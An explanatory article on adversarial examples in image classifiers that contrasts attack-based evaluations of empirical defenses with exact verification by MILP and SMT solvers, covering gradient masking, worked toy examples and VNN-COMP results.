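# Exact verification as a check on empirical adversarial defenses

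## What is an empirical defense, and why can attacks not prove that it works?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses. Most are empirical defenses, which are training methods or network changes that people trust, without proof, because known attacks fail against them. A smaller group, called certified defenses, uses training methods designed to give the resulting network a provable bound on its worst-case loss.

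Robustness can also be proved after training. An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, is a program that, given enough time, either proves that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an input or returns one. A researcher can therefore train a network with an empirical defense and then check, input by input, whether it is robust. Researchers began running such checks around 2017, when new attacks were already breaking defenses that had looked strong.

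### Small changes and how to measure them

An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. A tiny change to the pixel values can change which class it picks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier from Google, switched to a different class.

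A claim about robustness has to define what counts as a small change. Researchers write the change as a list of numbers δ, one per pixel value, and measure its size with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If someone shifts all 784 pixels of a small grey image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has size 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. The claim also sets a radius ε, and the allowed region is every valid image within ε of the original. It is doubtful whether any of these norms matches what looks similar to a person. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) called the choice of metric a difficult question and used L∞ and L1 for consistency with earlier work.

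The minimal distortion of an input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. A network is robust on an input at radius ε when the minimal distortion is larger than ε. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that a solver that can decide whether a network is robust at any given radius can, in principle, find the minimal distortion by a binary search over radii.

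An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong class, so resisting only targeted attacks is weaker evidence that a defense works than resisting untargeted ones.

Two image sets recur in this work. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, such as automobile and truck, with 3,072 pixel values per image. The usual L∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. On MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or white, researchers allow 0.1 or more.

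### Three attacks

The fast gradient method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse on image x with true label y. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

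For a linear two-class model, this single step gives the worst perturbation in the L∞ region. With n inputs and weights of average size m, it shifts the score by εmn, so invisible changes add up in an image with thousands of pixel values. A deep network is only roughly linear around an image, so the step is only a guess at the worst perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the allowed region after each one. With Π for that return,

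xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Attackers often run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a target class t. It minimizes

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), with g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

Here d is the distance, Z(x′) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The term g falls to zero once class t has the top score. A successful run finds an adversarial example at a known distance, so the minimal distortion for that target is at most that distance.

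All three attacks follow gradients, so each can end at a point that is only locally the best. When an attack fails on an input, either no adversarial example exists in the region or the search missed it, and the failure looks the same in both cases. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist, and it can arise even in a network with no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that standard attacks failed on ordinary ballot-reading networks because numerical instability had turned the gradients to zero. Checking every image is also infeasible, because at L∞ radius 0.1 each MNIST pixel can take at least 26 grey levels, which makes more than 10^1,100 images around a single digit.

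### Adversarial training

The best-known empirical defense trains the network on adversarial examples of itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and labels, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The trainer minimizes the loss while the attacker solves the inner maximization. If training could solve the inner maximization exactly and still reach a small enough loss on an image, no allowed perturbation of that image would fool the network.

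Nobody solves the inner maximization problem exactly during training. Mądry and colleagues instead use PGD, which finds a perturbation whose loss is at most the maximum. As Tjeng and colleagues observe, adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimizes an upper bound. The worst-case loss can still be high when the lower bound is low.

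The evidence that PGD nevertheless comes close to the maximum loss is experimental. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. The published histograms cover only five images, and every run used PGD, so they would not show an adversarial example that PGD cannot reach. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried, and they released both networks as a public challenge to attackers.

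### What attacks and proofs each establish

Suppose several people have examined the same network on the same test set, norm and radius. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attack accuracy is the share on which a given attack fails to cause an error. Verified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves robust within its time limit. Then

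verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Verified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because a proof covers every perturbation in the region. Attack accuracy is an upper bound because truly robust inputs survive every attack, and some inputs that are not robust survive too. Running more attacks, and counting an input as a survivor only if it withstands all of them, brings attack accuracy closer to the true value but never provides a lower bound. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain that one working attack is enough to defeat a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

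Suppose a network correctly classifies 100 unperturbed test inputs. An attack breaks 10 of them, so attack accuracy is 90%. An exact verifier then finds adversarial examples for 14, including the attack's 10, proves 80 robust, and reaches its time limit on the remaining 6. These 6 are timeouts, queries that end with neither a proof nor an adversarial example. Any number of them may be robust, so true robust accuracy is between 80% and 86%. The reported 90% was at least four points too high because the attack missed adversarial examples that the verifier found.

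The 86% in this example is the verifier upper bound, which is one minus the share of inputs that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier found an adversarial example. It is lower than the attack's 90% only because the verifier found everything the attack found. If an attack succeeds on an input where the verifier times out, pooling the two sets of adversarial examples gives the best upper bound.

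Papers use similar terms for different quantities, which can mislead readers. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" in standard usage means accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and the figure is sensitive to the attack's settings. This is an attack accuracy, whereas Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the true value.

### Judging a defense by its own attack

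Early evaluations often used the same attack for training and testing. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut an MNIST network's error on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network had been trained on examples of the same kind. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) objected that a network might only have fitted the attack, and they set out to measure robustness by other means.

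Bastani and colleagues wrote the network as a set of linear constraints. Its units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, so each unit adds a choice between off and on. Solving the problem with all those choices open would give the exact L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Bastani and colleagues considered it intractable. Exact verifiers, which use mixed-integer linear programming or satisfiability modulo theories, handle these choices directly. Bastani and colleagues instead fixed every unit in its state on the original image, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and searched only for adversarial examples that receive the label the network ranked second. Both shortcuts can miss a nearer adversarial example, so any error makes the measured distances too large and the measured share of vulnerable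 images too small.

Bastani and colleagues tested a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, with a radius of 20 on the 0–255 grey scale. They compared their linear program with an older attack from Szegedy's group based on L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer. They also trained copies of the network for two more rounds on the adversarial examples each method produced.

| Network | Vulnerable images found by L-BFGS | Vulnerable images found by linear program |
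|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained further on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained further on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The L-BFGS attack, which was used to train the second network, found 25% fewer vulnerable images for it than for the original network, but the linear program found only about 2.5% fewer. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the second network had overfitted to the L-BFGS examples. The fast gradient method found only one adversarial example for the original network in the whole test set.

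The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The two drops are 33 and 18 images out of 10,000, on one architecture. The comparison with the third network has another weakness. The linear-program examples had to beat the other classes by a much wider margin than the L-BFGS examples did, so the two training sets differed in more than the algorithm used to generate them. The linear program also undercounts vulnerable images by an unknown amount, so it cannot settle which network is more robust. The table clearly shows, however, that the L-BFGS attack missed most of the vulnerable images on all three networks.

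### The defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness but offered no proof. White-box robustness means robustness against an attacker who knows the network and its weights. Seven of the defenses relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each under the norm and radius its designers had chosen. The attack paper appeared at another conference, ICML, three months after ICLR, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

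Accuracy under attack fell steeply for some defenses. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, fell from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Another defense randomly resized and padded the image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and they had dismissed a stronger version of that attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients over the random choices.

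Thermometer encoding, the most instructive case, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. The new attack reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. The earlier measurements were therefore too high, and they made the encoding seem to help when it had weakened the network.

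The two defenses that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The version from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack by Athalye and colleagues. That figure is better tested than most, but it still measures accuracy only against the attacks that were tried. Carlini, Katz and their co-authors treated as an open question whether training against PGD makes a network robust to all attacks or only to the current ones.

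Attacks continue to break new empirical defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and its conference version, also from 2025, reports that a group of AI agents could break 37% of a collection of real research defenses without human help. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2024 defense that pairs every class with a dummy class to absorb adversarial examples. The defense scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks, but 29.52% under an attack that also steers examples away from the dummy class. In *TARO* (2026), two standard defenses that clean images with a diffusion model drop to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack. DiffBreak does not keep its changes within an L∞, L2 or L1 radius, so this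 result does not refute a claim of robustness within such a radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still classes adversarial training as empirically robust, although the method reduces ordinary accuracy and does not protect against kinds of perturbation outside its training.

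## How does an exact verifier test a robustness claim?

To test whether a network is robust on one image, an exact verifier takes the trained weights, the image, the correct label and the radius ε. It then searches the allowed region for a point where a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

### From a claim to a list of constraints

Let x be the image, λ its correct label and fᵢ(x′) the score of class i on a changed image x′. Tjeng and colleagues ask whether any x′ satisfies all of these conditions:

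−ε ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j

f_λ(x′) < max over μ ≠ λ of f_μ(x′)

This is a feasibility problem, in which a solver must either find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) instead formulates it as minimizing the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. An adversarial example exists exactly when the smallest margin in the region is negative.

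Nearly all of the verification problem is linear. Two inequalities per pixel define the L∞ region, and fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and (after training) batch normalization all compute weighted sums. With ten classes, there are nine possible wrong classes, so a verifier can run nine queries or combine them into one. Only the ReLUs prevent the verifier from solving the problem as an ordinary linear program.

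A toy network with one input shows the steps. Let s be the change to the input, with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1, and let the margin be

m(s) = 0.6 − ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 0.5)

The network is robust at radius 1 if m(s) stays above zero over the whole interval.

### Four inequalities for a ReLU

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) allows linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one ReLU, y = max(x, 0), where x now stands for the unit's input, and suppose that l ≤ x ≤ u throughout the region, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and write

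y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≥ 0

If a = 0, the last two inequalities force y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, and the first becomes 0 ≤ x − l, which is always true. If a = 1, the first two inequalities force y = x. The fourth then requires x ≥ 0, and the third becomes x ≤ u, which is always true. Together, the two cases allow every pair (x, y) that the ReLU can produce and no others, so the encoding is exact.

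A ReLU needs a binary variable only if it is unstable, meaning its input can take either sign within the region. Many units are stable, so a single linear equation can replace the ReLU. If u ≤ 0, the unit is off everywhere in the region and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is on everywhere and y = x.

In the toy network, the inputs to the two ReLUs range over [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5], so both are unstable and there are four cases:

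| ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 0.5) | Values of s | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0.6 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The smallest margin is 0.1, which proves robustness at radius 1. At radius 0.25, the second ReLU's input would stay between −0.75 and −0.25, so that unit would be stable and only two cases would remain.

The verifier must compute l and u before it can write the constraints. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, works forward one layer at a time. For a lower bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the smallest value its input can take and each negative weight by the largest. These bounds become loose in deep networks because they treat the inputs to a unit as independent. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer, so Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and linear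 programming only for units whose sign the interval bounds leave undetermined.

Tighter bounds make the verifier much faster. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, it took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds. A symmetric interval always contains zero, so the verifier had to treat every ReLU as unstable. The number of unstable ReLUs also predicts the running time better than the size of the network does. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. The one with about 121 unstable ReLUs per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with about 546 took 136 seconds.

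### Reluplex and the SMT route

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. A general-purpose SMT solver can treat each ReLU as either on or off, but n ReLUs may then produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a solver that delays these on-or-off choices as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs any that are outside their bounds, while keeping the equations satisfied. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It repairs a mismatch by changing one of the two variables. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five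 repairs to the same ReLU.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input v and two hidden units, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), whose sum is the output. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the hidden units, so the first hidden unit's output also becomes 0.5.
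3. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and this forces v = 0.5.
4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

Every condition now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting either ReLU.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, and four general SMT solvers solved at most two each. On harder queries, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

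Tjeng and colleagues later also used Gurobi, but with their tighter bounds, and found minimal distortions on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, so the earlier result did not show that SMT is the better approach. They took the Reluplex times from another group's measurements, which makes the exact ratio uncertain, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

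No exact verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by turning logic puzzles into ReLU networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. This formula represents one clause of a puzzle, and a network can combine many clauses. A verifier that was always fast would therefore quickly solve puzzles that no known method solves quickly in every case.

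### Robust accuracy and minimal distortion

With ε fixed, one check per test image gives bounds on true robust accuracy. A researcher can also find each image's minimal distortion. This takes more computation but gives the true robust accuracy at every ε, which is the share of images whose minimal distortion is above ε.

A MILP solver can minimize the distance directly. For L∞, Tjeng and colleagues add one variable e, require e ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and e ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel, and minimize e. For L1, they use a separate variable for each pixel and minimize the sum. L2 makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver. None of the three norms adds a binary variable.

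Reluplex only determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so Carlini and colleagues find the minimal distortion by binary search. For each of the nine wrong classes, they run the Carlini-Wagner attack and use the distance to its adversarial example as the upper end of the search range. The lower end is zero. Reluplex then checks a radius in between. A counterexample lowers the upper end, a proof that none exists raises the lower end, and the search stops when the two are less than 0.001 apart. The smallest result across the nine classes is the image's minimal distortion.

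The attack saves time without affecting the answer. A search starting from an adversarial example at L∞ distance 0.063 needs six halvings to reach the required precision, compared with ten from distance 1. Larger radii also tend to make each check slower. For one input to a collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. If Reluplex runs out of time, Carlini and colleagues report the smallest upper end reached so far, which is only an upper bound on the minimal distortion.

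The original Reluplex program handled only L∞. Carlini and colleagues added L1 by building absolute values out of ReLUs. They start from the identity

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

which holds because the right-hand side is x when x > y and y otherwise. Setting y = −x gives

|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x

For positive x the formula gives 2x − x = x, and for negative x it gives 0 − x = −x, so it is correct for every x. But it adds a lot of computation, because MNIST needs one extra ReLU for each of its 784 pixels, while the network under test had fewer than 100 hidden units. The extra ReLUs were avoidable in principle, because an upper limit on a sum of absolute values needs only linear inequalities like those Tjeng and colleagues use, which Reluplex can handle.

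### Proof, counterexample or timeout

A proof confirms the defender's claim for one image, one norm and one radius, if the verifier's arithmetic is reliable. The proof holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within that radius.

A counterexample refutes the claim for that image, and anyone can easily check it by running the network on it and seeing which class scores highest. When two programs disagree in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, the organizers accept the counterexample only if running the actual network confirms it, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

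A timeout neither supports nor refutes the claim. Researchers choose the time limit for convenience (Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds), and a longer one may settle the question. Counting timeouts as failures can therefore badly understate a defense's robustness. Xiao and colleagues gave a verifier an hour per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and it proved only 19% of the first 100 images robust at radius 0.1. Runs averaged about 50 minutes, so most of the missing proofs were probably timeouts. They then trained a similar network with a penalty on large weights and removed its smallest weights. With two minutes per image, the verifier proved 89.13% of the test set robust, while ordinary accuracy barely changed.

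### Why the verdict does not depend on gradients or training

The constraints contain the network's weights but no information about how they were trained. The solver also doesn't need to follow the gradient of the loss. Suppose the toy network's constant is 0.4 instead of 0.6. Every s above 0.4 is now an adversarial example, but the margin is flat wherever s is negative. Half of all PGD starting points are in this flat region, where the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The MILP solver also checks the cases where the first ReLU is on, so it finds the adversarial examples.

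The experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that training still affects how long verification takes. The encoding also has to represent the defense exactly. The method of Tjeng and colleagues can handle any network made of piecewise-linear layers, but not a defense that adds a smooth function such as a sigmoid.

Incomplete verifiers avoid most of the cost by solving an easier problem, called a relaxation. The usual one for a ReLU lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves

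y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The relaxed constraints describe a triangle that contains the true ReLU along with many pairs (x, y) that the ReLU cannot produce. If the margin stays positive under this relaxation, the network is robust. If it falls below zero, the cause may be a real adversarial example or one of the impossible pairs.

The triangle relaxation can fail to prove a true claim, as it does for the original toy network with the constant 0.6. At s = 0.5, the first ReLU outputs 0.5, but the triangle allows values up to 0.75, which gives a relaxed margin of 0.6 − 0.75 + 0 = −0.15. The claim is true because the actual minimum margin is 0.1, but more computing time on the same relaxation would not prove it.

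The gap is also large on real networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared several relaxations with exact results on small MNIST networks that had no robust training. The best L∞ lower bound from the relaxations was less than half the true minimal distortion, so a relaxation might prove robustness only up to radius 0.05 for a network that is robust at 0.1.

The tightness of a relaxed bound depends on how the network was trained, but the accuracy of an exact verdict does not. Certified training fits a network to a particular relaxation. Xiao and colleagues point to two certified defenses that each gave much weaker bounds on networks trained by the other's method. Adversarial training does not fit a network to any relaxation, so a poor relaxed bound on an adversarially trained network is weak evidence that the network lacks robustness.

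### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Current verifiers combine relaxations with case splitting in a scheme called branch and bound. The verifier computes a relaxed lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the region into an "on" part and an "off" part, and bounds each part separately. One split is enough for the original toy network. Where s ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals s exactly and the margin is at least 0.1. Where s < 0, that ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 0.6. Bunel, Lu and colleagues showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) that Reluplex and the MILP methods are special cases of this scheme.

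Since then, the main advance has been in computing the bounds faster. Older programs solved a linear program for every part. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead passes linear bounds backward through the network, which a graphics processor can do for many parts at once. Earlier methods of this kind left out the conditions that splitting adds, so they could fail to detect that a part was empty, like the fourth row of the toy network's table. *Beta-CROWN* includes those conditions through adjustable multipliers, which it tunes by gradient steps. Every allowed setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound, so bad gradients can only make the verifier slower. On a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, the method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

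α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on this work, won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. It still uses a MILP encoding for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which follows the SMT tradition, came second in 2025. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, was created in two months by a team at Stony Brook University using the coding agent Claude Code.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), also gives a rough idea of what the exact search adds. It reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs a PGD attack, then tries a relaxation, and never splits.

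| Verifier | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter of the proofs. The table somewhat exaggerates the gap, because SuperSimple took part in fewer of the benchmarks and many of the 3,373 queries concern problems other than image robustness.

Exact verifiers still time out on some queries. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers that had certified training, which usually makes proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, including 14.33% of the queries for the network with the most timeouts.

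## How can a verifier tell real robustness from gradient masking?

PGD may fail on an image because the network is robust or because its gradients are useless to the attack. Further attacks can expose useless gradients, but only an exact verifier can show that the network is robust.

Gradient masking is about as old a problem as exact verification of defenses. According to *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues coined the term in 2017. They had observed that black-box attacks, which don't use the network's weights, could break defensive distillation, a training method that had resisted white-box attacks.

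### How gradients fail

The simplest failure is a gradient of exactly zero, as on the flat part of the toy network's margin, where all the relevant ReLUs are off. A small but nonzero gradient does not hinder an L∞ attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because a slope of 10^−16 produces the same step as a slope of 1.

Some defenses include an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, and the string stays the same until the value crosses 0.6 or 0.7. The derivative is zero between these thresholds and does not exist at them. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally in the forward direction but replaced its jumps with ramps when they computed gradients. On a network that used the encoding without adversarial training, accuracy at radius 0.031 was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under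 the new one.

If a defense adds fresh random noise on every run, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs, as in the attack on random resizing and padding. PixelDefend cleans images with a long optimization loop that acts like a very deep network, so the gradient can shrink toward zero or grow out of control as it passes back through the loop.

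### Zero gradients from rounding

Mahmood and colleagues showed how rounding erased the gradients of their undefended networks, which classified 40-by-50-pixel images of ballot bubbles as marked or blank. For one of them, the standard 20-layer network ResNet-20, the first PGD gradient was zero on all 1,000 test bubbles.

The cause was the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, turns class scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. On one marked image the scores were 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank":

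e^49.218 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 and e^−48.582 ≈ 8.0 × 10^−22

The probability of "blank" should be about 3 × 10^−43. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10^−38, and the computed probability was 0. The probability of "marked" rounded to 1. The gradient was therefore (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), and multiplying it back through the earlier layers gave zero for every pixel. A similar-looking image had scores of 18.516 and −18.059, so its smaller probability was about 10^−16 and its gradient was not zero.

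Mahmood and colleagues then attacked the difference between the two scores, which involves no exponentials. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under attack after training on two sets of images.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
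| Clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker may replace the whole image, so any accuracy above 0% means that the attack has failed. The cross-entropy attack fails this test on both networks. At 8/255, the better attack breaks every image on one network and none on the other. Gradient masking had therefore badly inflated the first network's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack. The second network's 100% accuracy may be correct, but it only shows that the attacks found no adversarial examples, not that none exist.

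Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the rounding error to the gap between the two highest scores, z₁ and z₂. Until the attack succeeds, the useful part of the cross-entropy gradient is

(1 − p₁) · ∇(z₂ − z₁)

where p₁ is the probability of the top class. A wide gap pushes p₁ so close to 1 that the computer loses the factor in front. Their remedy is to divide all the scores by the current gap, multiply by a constant and only then compute the loss. With a constant of 1, the ballot image's gap of 97.8 becomes 1 and the probability of "blank" rises to about 0.27. The rescaling does not change which class scores highest, so any adversarial example the attack finds is genuine.

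A verifier avoids this kind of masking altogether, because its constraints contain no loss function.

### What the warning signs can show

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack may be suffering from masked gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterated one | More steps should help, so the iterated attack is probably stuck | On a flat surface both attacks fail equally |
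| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Knowing the weights should never hurt | A poor black-box attack reveals nothing |
| An attack with unlimited radius fails on some images | Some valid image always gets a different class | It does not show whether adversarial examples exist at the claimed radius |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A guided search should beat blind guessing | Samples rarely hit a small adversarial region |
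| A much larger radius does not raise the success rate | A larger region should hold many more adversarial examples | Success can rise with radius while the attack still misses many images |

The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network, which is a sign of gradient masking. Random sampling is the least sensitive check. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

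All five signs concern the attack, so a network that shows one may still be robust at the claimed radius, even though its reported accuracy is unreliable. Masking is still possible when none of the signs appears, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case.

Some papers have nevertheless treated passing the checks as proof. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) runs all five on a new defense and concludes that it does not rely on masking. That conclusion calls for caution because accuracy was 44.83% under 40-step PGD but 39.43% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 5.4% of the images, even though the defense passed every check. These figures do not show whether masking caused the misses.

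Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found a clearer counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network, had passed the checklist. They combined it with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it at radius 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 noise samples, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but concede that even the longer list may miss some cases.

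*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign of gradient masking, a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and the strongest attack available. Two published defenses, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, show such a gap. The gap reveals cases where the local gradient is a poor guide, but someone has to choose the threshold.

### Attacking without gradients

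Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested defenses with SPSA, an optimization method that needs only the network's outputs. SPSA picks a random list v of +1s and −1s, one per pixel value, and compares the margin m at two nearby points:

g = [m(x + δv) − m(x − δv)] / (2δ) · v

The average of many such estimates approximates the gradient, and the attack steps in the direction that lowers the margin. Because δ is a finite distance, SPSA can cross small jumps and ripples that make the exact derivative useless. But it takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 8,192 for up to 100 steps, which limited their test of PixelDefend to 100 images.

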